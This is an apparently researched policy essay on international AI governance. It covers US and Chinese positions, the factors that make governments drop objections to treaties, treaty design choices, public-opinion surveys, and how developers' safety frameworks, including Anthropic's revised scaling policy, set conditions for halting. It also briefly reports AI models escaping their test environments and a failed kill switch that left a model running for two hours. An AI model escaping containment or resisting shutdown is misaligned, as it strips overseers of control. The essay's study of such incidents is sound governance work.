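The US signed the Council of Europe's convention under President Biden but refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks into Trump's second term. It gave no immediate reason, though The Independent mentioned reports that American officials disliked wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

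On 19 November 2026, two months after his UN speech, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

Between those two speeches, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

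These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because neither the channel nor the New Delhi declaration gives an outside body any power. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the administration seems to object mainly to delegation, and much less to talks or to safety rules of its own. It also has a respectable argument, since a deal between the US and China would cover far more frontier developers than the Call for Control does.

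That argument depends on the two governments making a deal. They were due to work out the details of the channel in Shenzhen, but news reports described no finished arrangement. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of safety talks had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

### China asks for global rules

China's stated position is almost the reverse. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. In summer 2026 Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In Shenzhen he said the US and China should keep AI "always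 under human control".

China has joined only the most general AI declarations and has not signed the Call for Control, although the Call asks for much the same thing.

Zeng and colleagues suggest what a principled Chinese objection would look like, though they wrote before the Call appeared and do not speak for the government. They want a framework centered on the UN, with wide representation for developing countries. A coalition that starts with 20 mostly European governments falls short of that. And if other countries won't sell China their best chips, Beijing can fairly ask why it should accept their limits on its models.

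A less generous reading is that China's support for an organization that does not exist yet commits it to little, and that a headquarters in Shanghai would give China the home advantage it dislikes other countries having. China's position has at least been steadier than the American one. The channel with Washington will be a better test of that position, because China would then have to report something.

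### Five explanations for fading objections

When a government that objected to an agreement later joins it, observers tend to credit whatever happened just before. The usual explanations make different predictions about when a government will drop its objections and what would make it object again.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What could bring the objection back |
|---|---|---|
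| Drafters weakened the text | The objector joins soon after its complaint has been met | A stricter protocol or interpretation |
| Costs proved low | Outsiders join after watching early members | A rise in the cost of complying |
| Domestic law caught up | Governments with a matching law join first | Repeal of the law |
| The government changed | Positions shift after elections, in either direction | Another election |
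| Incidents or public opinion made refusal costly | Several governments move at once after a shock | Fading public attention |

One explanation is that early objections fade when the text is weakened. The Council of Europe's convention fits this, since the US signed it on the day it opened, after winning states a choice in how to cover private companies. But the UK complained that the Paris statement was too loose, so weakening it further would not have helped. The Paris Call also dropped mandatory testing without winning over Japan or the US.

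Objections may fade when an agreement becomes less of a burden, but this is hard to test for AI because agreements have not yet burdened anyone much. It clearly mattered for ozone, where chemical companies accepted limits once they expected to sell substitutes. The UK offers one small test for AI. If it feared American displeasure, it could watch what happened to countries that signed the Call for Control. Three of them were still welcome in the US-led declaration on AI supply chains in November, and Burnham announced his guardrails two weeks later. The timing fits, though he had more pressing reasons to act by then.

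The EU ratified the convention once its AI Act was in place, which fits the explanation that states hold back until their domestic law is ready. But Germany, Spain and Ireland signed the Call for Control at its launch while France, Italy and Poland did not, even though the same AI Act applies in all six. Having the law ready makes joining easier, but it evidently isn't enough to make a state join.

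**A change of government** explains the American turn between September 2024 and February 2025 far better than anything else does. It doesn't explain the UK's behavior well, because Keir Starmer's government signed the convention and then refused to sign the Paris statement. Burnham has since replaced Starmer and talks about AI risk far more, but he didn't sign the Call for Control. A further test will come in the US, where Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 but the president still decides which declarations to endorse. If the US joins a multilateral safety text before January 2029, the cause will be something other than a change of president.

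**Incidents and public pressure**

In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. Fladgate also describes an automated kill switch that failed, leaving a model running for more than two hours, and reports that OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns. In the same month 20 countries signed the Call, Burnham put AI at the center of his UN speech, and Trump and Xi agreed on their channel. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders.

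Many governments moved at once, which a shock should produce and the other four explanations don't predict. In Britain, the pressure had been building for longer. Fortune reported that by July more than 125 lawmakers had backed a campaign to treat superintelligence as a security threat. Burnham's November announcement followed both a briefing from the AI Security Institute on the growing risks and a cyberattack on the welfare department that he said AI tools had probably enabled.

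The shock did not sway every leader, and Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" in the same month. It also did not push governments toward any particular text, because a leader who needs to be seen acting can start an initiative instead of joining someone else's, as Burnham and Macron both did. Incidents put pressure on governments to act, but each new declaration makes it easier for them to refuse the others.

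### Do states withdraw their reservations?

Reservations have a start date and sometimes an end date, so researchers can measure directly whether this kind of objection fades. The best evidence comes from human rights treaties, to which states have made many reservations.

In *Qualified Ratification* (2007), Neumayer found that liberal democracies attach more reservations to treaties than other states do. He took this as a sign that they expect to carry the treaties out. An early objection, like a slow ratification, can therefore come from a state that intends to comply.

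In *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime*, Boyes, Eldredge and colleagues (2024) found that pressure from peer states and periodic reviews by expert committees both make states more likely to withdraw their reservations to the nine core UN human rights treaties. Domestic law can also matter. Egypt changed its nationality law in 2004 so that mothers could pass on their citizenship, and in 2008 it withdrew its reservation on that point to the UN convention on women's rights. Morocco followed the same sequence between 2007 and 2011.

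A reservation can remain after the reason for it is gone. When the US ratified the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as minors. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2005, but the reservation is still in place.

In the Council of Europe's AI convention, the declaration on private companies is the nearest equivalent to a reservation. If AI treaties work like human rights treaties, regular reviews by the Conference of the Parties might persuade a state that chose "other appropriate measures" to accept the fuller duties. The effect would probably be weaker for AI, because accepting those duties could put a state's companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, a risk that giving up a reservation on nationality law does not carry.

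### Objections that last or return

Governments sometimes leave agreements they joined willingly. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, a small fraction of all ratifications. Canada had ratified the Kyoto Protocol but announced in 2011 that it would leave, raising the rivalry objection that the agreement did not cover the US and China, the two largest emitters.

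The land-mine ban is a more worrying precedent for AI. It spread quickly in the 1990s, and for years few people expected a European democracy to leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced that they would. The treaty's terms had not changed, but the five countries had grown more afraid of an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A government that accepted limits on its AI models could likewise abandon them if it came to believe that a rival was pulling ahead.

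American objections to treaties can last for decades, partly because ratification requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The US signed the UN conventions on women's rights in 1980 and on children's rights in 1995, but has ratified neither. The Law of the Sea convention suggests that better drafting doesn't always win over objectors. President Reagan rejected it in 1982 over its rules on deep-sea mining. Other governments agreed to rewrite those rules in 1994, largely to satisfy the US, and President Clinton sent the result to the Senate. More than 30 years later, the full Senate has not voted on it. Opponents have since moved on to a broader objection to giving power to an international body.

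States sometimes follow the rules of treaties they haven't joined. The US Navy follows most of the Law of the Sea's rules on navigation, and American officials regularly rely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the US signed in 1970 but never ratified. An AI agreement could likewise influence American practice even if the US didn't join, but the parties would have no right to reports from the US or to inspections there.

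A president can also disown a predecessor's signature. In 2000 Clinton signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and in 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the US did not intend to join. The Trump administration does not seem to have done this with the Council of Europe's AI convention. Overheid.nl still listed the US as a signatory in October 2026, so a later president could pursue ratification without signing again.

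## Which design features speed uptake, and at what price?

Negotiators choose the terms on which states join, though not who governs in Washington or Beijing. They can require few ratifications for the agreement to take effect, let governments keep their existing laws, pay some of their costs, or close members' markets to states that don't join. Several of these features attract members by requiring less of them. Payments and market access are the main exceptions, and they have their own drawbacks.

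### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Many scholars assume a trade-off between depth and participation. A standard example is the Mediterranean pollution plan. Governments reached consensus on it by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then got worse.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members, using 211 environmental treaties open to every country. They recorded the features in each treaty's text and counted its ratifications up to 2006. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered that count, allowing for the treaty's age and subject.

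| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Help for any member | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes, but not if protocols are left out |

Quantified targets deter states from joining. But the researchers recorded only whether a treaty had such a target, not whether it also prescribed the means, so the result doesn't show that leaving the means open helps. The 1985 sulphur protocol would count as having a quantified target, even though it let states make the required 30 percent cut by any method. An AI treaty that required tests for every model above a fixed amount of training computation might well deter states in the same way, whoever chose the tests.

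States did not avoid treaties with monitoring or enforcement. They may not mind being watched, or they may know that the provisions are weak, which Bernauer and colleagues cannot rule out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since few environmental treaties punish anyone. Monitoring could also deter participation more in AI agreements, because testing an unreleased model might reveal a great deal that a competitor would pay for, whereas measuring sulphur reveals little.

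The enormous figure for helping developing countries probably overstates the effect of that help. Negotiators who need poor countries to join are more likely to offer it, so the figure partly reflects which treaties were meant to be universal. Koremenos makes the general point in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), based on a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, that negotiators fit the provisions to the problem. About half of her agreements provide for settling disputes, and the other half often had less need to. Comparing treaties with and without a feature therefore partly means comparing different problems. Bernauer and colleagues also suspect that they underestimated how much specific duties deter states from joining, because negotiators may water down a text until nearly everyone can accept it. The hardest problems may never produce a treaty, in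 which case these comparisons omit them.

Still, the study is good evidence against the simplest version of the trade-off. The model predicts 145 ratifications for the Montreal Protocol, which has targets, monitoring, enforcement and aid, and only 56 for the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which has none of them. The actual numbers in 2006 were 164 and 59.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a weak trade-off in flexible agreements. Bernauer and colleagues cite a formal model in which the trade-off appears only if all members must set their policy at the same level. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, gives the same explanation for why comparisons across agreements have found so little evidence of the trade-off. If each member can choose its own level, a reluctant state can join without lowering the others to the level it will accept. However, outsiders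 can then learn very little from the number of members about how much any of them is doing.

### A low threshold for entry into force

A low ratification threshold lets a few willing states bring a treaty into force without waiting for the rest. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications. The main evidence that this helps comes from treaties with high or awkward thresholds, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which a handful of governments have kept out of force for 30 years.

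A simple game shows how the threshold changes each state's reasons for joining. Suppose a state gives up 10 to join the ten states' testing treaty, and its tests give each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state that joins alone has a net loss of 7. If all ten join, each receives 30 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 20. Yet without a threshold none of them joins, because a state's own membership brings it 3 and requires it to give up 10, whatever the others do.

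Now suppose that nobody pays until a set number of states have ratified. A threshold of three is too low, because each member would get 9 and pay 10. With a threshold of four, each member gets 12 and gains 2. If one of the four stayed out, the treaty would fail and that state would gain nothing, so each has a reason to join. A fifth state does better by staying out, because it gets 12 without paying and would gain only 5 by joining.

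| Threshold | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain for all ten | Refusals the treaty survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 6 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 140 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders | 200 | 0 |

A threshold of ten gives the best result because every state's participation is decisive and none can free-ride. It also lets any one state block the treaty. A government whose costs were above 30 would refuse to join. One that wanted to join could pretend otherwise and demand payment, since the other nine would lose a total of 180 if it refused. Russia bargained over Kyoto in roughly this way.

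A low threshold can also slow the first ratifications. In the table, outsiders gain six times as much as members at a threshold of four, so every state would prefer to be one of the six that wait. This incentive to wait probably doesn't explain the AI convention's delay, because joining requires so little of a government.

In the game every state's membership counts equally, which is plainly wrong for AI. Four states without a frontier developer could bring a testing treaty into force and make almost no difference to safety. The Montreal and Paris agreements dealt with this by requiring a minimum share of consumption or emissions, as well as a minimum number of parties, before they took effect. An AI treaty could require a minimum share of the computing power used to train frontier models, but a high threshold would give the US, and perhaps China, a veto over its entry into force.

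Drafters could set separate conditions for the treaty's entry into force and for its testing duties. The treaty might enter into force after five ratifications, so that its institutions could start work, while the expensive testing duties would apply only once states with a set share of AI computing power had joined. States would then risk little by joining early. But the testing duties would never take effect if the large powers stayed out.

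### Counting existing law as compliance

A government can ratify quickly if its current laws already meet the agreement's requirements, as the EU did with the AI convention. Bernauer and colleagues list studies of economic, human rights, environmental and security treaties which found that states are less likely to ratify when they would have to change their behavior. Removing the need to change should therefore lead more states to ratify.

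Letting states count existing law as compliance can speed adoption, but those states then don't have to change anything. Checking whether the existing law works can address this problem. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, rates countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their written rules (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). China accepts foreign flight-crew licenses only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

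Under a similar rule, the state that relied on its product-liability law would have to produce the test results the law had generated, and could keep the law if they were good enough. Deciding what is good enough is difficult because AI has no equivalent of the aviation minimum.

### Reservations and opt-outs

If a treaty allows reservations, a state that objects to one clause can join without accepting it. The evidence that this speeds uptake is mostly indirect. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies in which treaties with escape clauses and other flexible terms received more ratifications. A reservation usually weakens a treaty more than an escape clause does, because it can remove a duty permanently rather than suspend it in difficult times. Governments also tend to opt out of the duties that would have changed their behavior most.

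The AI convention lets states choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies, which works much like an opt-out, and a state can keep that choice indefinitely. Under the Council of Europe's own 1999 criminal law convention on corruption, by contrast, a reservation lapses after three years unless the state renews it, and the monitoring body can ask the government to explain why the reservation is still needed. With the same rule in the AI convention, reluctant governments could still join on the same terms, but they would have to defend their choice every three years, possibly under a different minister.

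### Later deadlines for some parties

Giving parties extra time to comply weakens an agreement less than exempting them, because they are still supposed to comply eventually. The Montreal Protocol gave many developing countries ten extra years, but it later offered them money too, so nobody can say how much the extra time achieved by itself.

Long exemptions can be hard to end. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property gave the least developed countries until 2006 to apply most of its rules, and WTO members have since extended the deadline three times, most recently to July 2034. A state that has had a long exemption has good reason to ask for another, and the other members may find it awkward to refuse a poor country.

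Ten extra years to comply would be far too long for a frontier developer, which might release dozens of models in that time. The delay would do little harm in a country that trains no such models. An AI treaty could therefore base the extra time on a country's AI activity instead of its income, and end it once a data center above a certain size opened there. Otherwise a developer might move its training to that country to escape the rules.

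### Money and technical help

In the ten-state game, a fifth state loses 7 by joining but gives the other nine a combined benefit of 27. If the nine pay it between 7 and 27, everyone is better off. The treaty does not have to become weaker, because the donors pay from their own budgets.

The treaty record fits this reasoning. In Bernauer and colleagues' data, financial help matters most to the poorest tenth and poorest quarter of countries, as we would expect if the money attracts them.

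Between 1950 and 2011, across 178 environmental agreements and 154 countries, states were more likely to join an agreement if it had a fund, and more likely still if contributions were voluntary or if only selected members could draw on the money. Compulsory contributions presumably deter rich countries. But donors can stop contributing to a voluntary fund, so a country that has built a testing office on foreign money may have to close it when a donor's government changes.

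None of the AI texts since Bletchley has a fund comparable to Montreal's. September's Call for Control asks for countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but doesn't specify who would pay. Zeng and colleagues note that the UN Secretary-General has reported to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building.

Members should probably share some help, such as test methods and incident warnings, with outsiders. One idea in the environmental literature is to share research only with members, so that others join to get it. But if members withheld test methods or incident warnings, outsiders' models would become more dangerous to everyone, including members. Subsidized computing power would be a better reward to reserve for members.

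Funding is unlikely to persuade the US and China, the states that matter most, to join the Call for Control, because neither has stayed out for lack of money to test models.

### Amendments that bind unless a state objects

A treaty amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, so each revision needs a new round of ratification. The 1960 convention on safety at sea had this problem, because two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. Under this rule, called tacit acceptance, an amendment that takes effect binds every party except those that objected. Governments have updated the convention many times since.

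Tacit acceptance, which lets an amendment take effect unless parties object, is attractive for AI because computing thresholds may need frequent revision. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for parties to review a treaty's threshold at least once a year, and an argument by other researchers that regulators should revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. National parliaments don't ratify amendments that quickly. The EU uses a version of tacit acceptance in its AI Act, where the Commission can change the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. The Council of Europe's AI convention instead requires every party to accept an amendment before it enters into force, which will get harder as more parties join.

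Tacit acceptance helps strengthen an agreement after states have joined, but it could make them slower to join. A government may hesitate to accept duties that others will write later, especially if its parliament would have no vote on them. In July 2025 the US used its right to reject amendments to the World Health Organization's health regulations, citing American sovereignty. The amendments took effect that September for the states that had not rejected them.

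It is hard to tell how common such hesitation is. Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties whose members decide by unanimity attract no more ratifications than others, even though unanimity gives each state a veto. This suggests that losing the veto would deter few governments, at least in environmental policy. A sensible compromise would be to use tacit acceptance for thresholds and lists of tests, and keep full ratification for new duties.

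### Forms that avoid a vote in parliament

Governments join agreements far more quickly when they don't need a legislative vote. Between 1939 and 1989, the US concluded 702 treaties with the Senate's consent and 11,698 executive agreements without it. Many of those agreements were routine, so the ratio exaggerates how much legal form matters. Governments have also joined AI declarations far faster than the convention, but these texts also differ in more than legal form.

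Letting a president join an agreement without a vote in Congress speeds uptake but makes the commitment less durable, as the American exits from the Paris climate agreement showed. It also limits what the agreement can contain, because a president acting alone can promise only what existing law allows, as the Biden administration found in the Council of Europe talks. If testing needs a new law, Congress will still have to vote on it later.

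A government could sign a declaration now and a treaty once the law has passed. The danger is that the declaration satisfies the public and nobody pursues the treaty.

### What the public will support

Governments sometimes blame their voters for weak agreements. Researchers can test this claim with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented agreements whose features vary at random. If people choose agreements with independent monitoring more often, the monitoring must be the reason, because the other features are the same on average with or without it.

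In an experiment, Bechtel and Scheve asked 8,500 people in France, Germany, the UK and the US to judge four pairs of climate agreements each (*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, 2012; published as *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, 2013). Cost mattered most, and doubling it from 0.5 to 1 percent of national income cut support by 10 percentage points. Raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 added 9 points, and raising it to 160 added 15. People also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to monitoring by the governments themselves. A small penalty for missing targets raised support slightly, while larger penalties lowered it.

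Fairness seems to partly explain why people prefer broad membership. The researchers also had people play a small giving game, and those who matched others' generosity were almost twice as sensitive to how many countries joined an agreement. Jordan's *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (2013), a Stanford University summary, reports that changing a treaty's design turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the four countries and raised US support from 29 to 47 percent.

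The largest comparable experiment on AI gave similar results. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China in the summer of 2024 for *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. Respondents saw hypothetical agreements that varied in the number of countries, who led the drafting, the subject and the type of enforcement. Broad participation appealed to people most. They also preferred the UN to lead the drafting and wanted some enforcement.

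In a December 2025 survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, governments or companies, and national or international rules. People chose the safety option 12 percentage points more often than the innovation option. The overall preference for international rules was about a quarter as large. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules, people in China preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference.

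Another American survey, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), was more encouraging. It found that people who rated US dominance in AI as very important still preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to oversee the technology. Who leads the oversight may matter more than whether it is national or international. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese both trust their own government most on AI and the rival government least. An agreement that either power visibly led would therefore struggle to win public support in the other.

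These surveys make it difficult to blame voters for vague agreements. But neither of the two AI experiments told people the price of an agreement, and price affected support most in the climate study. Support for international testing might fall if people learned that it would delay a medical tool or eliminate jobs in their city.

### Market access for members only

In the ten-state game, suppose members stop trading AI products with outsiders, and each outsider loses 8 as a result. A state that joins still loses 7 on balance, but one that stays out now loses 8, so every state prefers to join. The trade ban removes the advantage of waiting without reducing the agreement's depth.

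This calculation holds only if the members' market is so large that losing access to it would hurt. Four small states could not impose a loss of 8 on anyone. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits put pressure on nonmembers because the largest economies had joined. Such limits also harm people outside the negotiations, such as a company in a poor country that loses its customers because its government was slow to write a law.

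Trager and colleagues have worked out the most detailed version for AI, an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work with national regulators to set minimum standards for civilian AI, then check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

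Aviation and shipping already work in roughly this way. ICAO audits countries' aviation oversight but does not ground planes. The US aviation regulator runs its own checks against ICAO standards and can then bar a country's airlines from American airports. Similarly, ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short.

Trager and colleagues' proposal leaves each government some choice of means. They sketch a licensing system for large models, the firms that train them and big data centers, but they think other national mechanisms could also qualify if they meet the standards. A small country could ask the international organization to monitor its companies, while the country itself kept only the power to punish them. Frontier states would inspect their own developers, so that foreign officials would not see the most valuable secrets.

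Trager and colleagues' cleverest suggestion is to make restricting trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification. Punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too, so each state hopes that another will do it. Under this proposal, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate, so members would need to act together to avoid enforcement rather than to start it.

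The same arrangement could also unravel. If one key market left, other countries would have to choose between access to that market and their certificates, and Trager and colleagues accept that a few departures might lead to many more. Writing in 2023, they also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. The problem looks worse now that the US opposes any international body with power over AI. Countries that tried to start the arrangement without the US would have to ban or replace the American models their own companies use.

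Tracing the goods would be much harder than in aviation. A plane has to land somewhere, but anyone can download a published model and run it at home, which makes it unclear which country the AI comes from. Programmers also use AI to write code for all kinds of products, so an importer of washing machines might have to find out which model the manufacturer's engineers had used. Limiting the ban to AI models and services would be practical, but it would remove most of the pressure on outsiders.

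A certificate could also give false comfort. Current tests cannot establish that a model is safe, as the UK's AI institute has acknowledged. Trager and colleagues partly avoid this problem by certifying the regulator instead of the model, but a well-run regulator using poor tests would still pass. Writing better tests might require knowledge that frontier states don't want to share. As a workaround, the organization could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reasons, but many other governments wouldn't accept that on trust.

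The models that Trager and colleagues borrow from have an encouraging record, but it is hard to interpret. Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but aircraft also improved enormously over that period, so it is unclear how much of the decline is due to international standards. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure money laundering well, so it is unclear whether it fell as compliance rose.

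Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later. The EU is the obvious candidate because it has a large market, an AI law, and experience of certifying countries by itself. For more than 20 years it has let personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy law it judges adequate, and Japan and South Korea are among those that strengthened their protections to qualify. But when the EU's top court struck down the arrangement with the US in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, the Commission negotiated another each time because European companies depended on American services. An AI certifier would be similarly tempted to accommodate any country whose models its members could not do without.

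## How do developers turn shared aims into their own rules, and do they keep them?

One of the ten states ratified the testing treaty and then sent its companies a letter. The letter's effect depends on the companies, and there is now some evidence of what real companies do. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to write their own safety frameworks, set their own risk limits and publish both before the next summit, in France.

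Most of the leading developers published their rules on time. Establishing whether they follow those rules is much harder, and one developer has since withdrawn its most important promise.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out how a company turns a general aim into its own rule. The company assesses a frontier model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It then explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if they don't. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

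The company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the text limits those choices only lightly. The company should explain each threshold with examples and define it clearly enough to tell whether a model has crossed it. Thresholds should also align with any relevant international agreement that the company's home government has joined. Governments have not yet agreed on any thresholds of this kind, so that clause has not yet applied.

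A company may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold details that would reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

### Who published on time

According to the dates on the documents, nine of the 16 had published a finished framework by the end of the French summit on 11 February 2025. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft by then, which it finished that August. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu AI) missed the deadline.

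Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before Seoul, so this part of the promise required nothing new of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the ten days before the deadline, which suggests the date mattered.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists published frameworks from 12 of them. METR's running tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six of the other eight had published nothing, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The commitments set no penalty for missing or limited frameworks.

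### What would make a company stop

The promise not to build or release a model whose risks it can't control is the one most likely to cost a company money. The frameworks turn it into quite different rules. These are the versions that METR compared in December 2025, some of which have changed since:

| Developer | What triggers a halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce | Development and deployment |
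| Meta | A "critical" risk that it cannot reduce | Development (for a "high" risk, only release) |
| OpenAI | A "critical" capability for which it has not yet specified safeguards | Further development |
| G42 | Failure to reach the required safeguards or the required security | Deployment is restricted if safeguards fall short; development stops if security does |
| Amazon | A critical capability that its safeguards cannot contain | Deployment |
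| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, or is dishonest at least half the time on a test called MASK | Deployment |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed trigger; it lists examples of when a risk counts as acceptable | Decided case by case |

By METR's count, nine of the 12 frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Both counts are generous in including Google DeepMind, because the passages METR quotes mostly describe when the company may go ahead, such as when it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

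xAI's rule is the easiest to check and probably the weakest, since a model that was dishonest on 49 percent of the MASK questions would pass. The others depend on words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate", which the company interprets itself. At OpenAI an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate takes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not count a danger that other companies' models already pose.

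Some of this variation in companies' rules is reasonable, since a company that publishes a model's weights can't switch the model off afterwards. But that doesn't explain why one company would stop developing a model with a given capability while another would only stop its release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, but it removed that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

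Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **Rivals.** Some safeguards make sense only if other developers adopt them too. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead.
- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
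- **Unattainable security.** The RAND research institute has described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic changed its safety policy. The company moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop states from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and promised to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. The new policy adds a public list of safety goals, which are not firm commitments, and a risk report every three to six months that can cover models used only inside the company.

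Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, disliked the revision at first but later came to see it more favorably. They had never thought a pause likely. The original policy already let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened that exception to cover rivals who were about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old design also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They think being honest about such limits is better than retaining a promise the company would break under pressure.

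Others saw the revision as a breach of Anthropic's commitments. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely hold this view. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote about it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter on that post recalled that none of the Anthropic employees they had talked to about the earlier policy had said it depended on what other companies did.

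The critics seem right to me about how the company had presented its policy, but whether pausing alone would have helped is a separate question.

The Seoul text doesn't settle whether a company that replaces its most important rule has broken its commitments. It allows a company's approach to all eight numbered commitments, including the one that contains the promise not to deploy, to "evolve" if the company gives reasons. A company can therefore argue that it has kept its commitments if it publicly explains the change, as Anthropic did at length.

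Competition has affected other frameworks too. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Not every revision has loosened the rules. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, covers harmful manipulation and models that resist human control. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding new reporting. Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July.

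### Hiroshima asks for answers

The Seoul commitments are one of several international agreements that companies can turn into their own rules. Another is the code of conduct for developers that the Hiroshima AI Process produced in October 2023. It lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limits, and lets each organization decide how to carry them out.

In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework. Organizations fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first cycle that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies that are not frontier developers.

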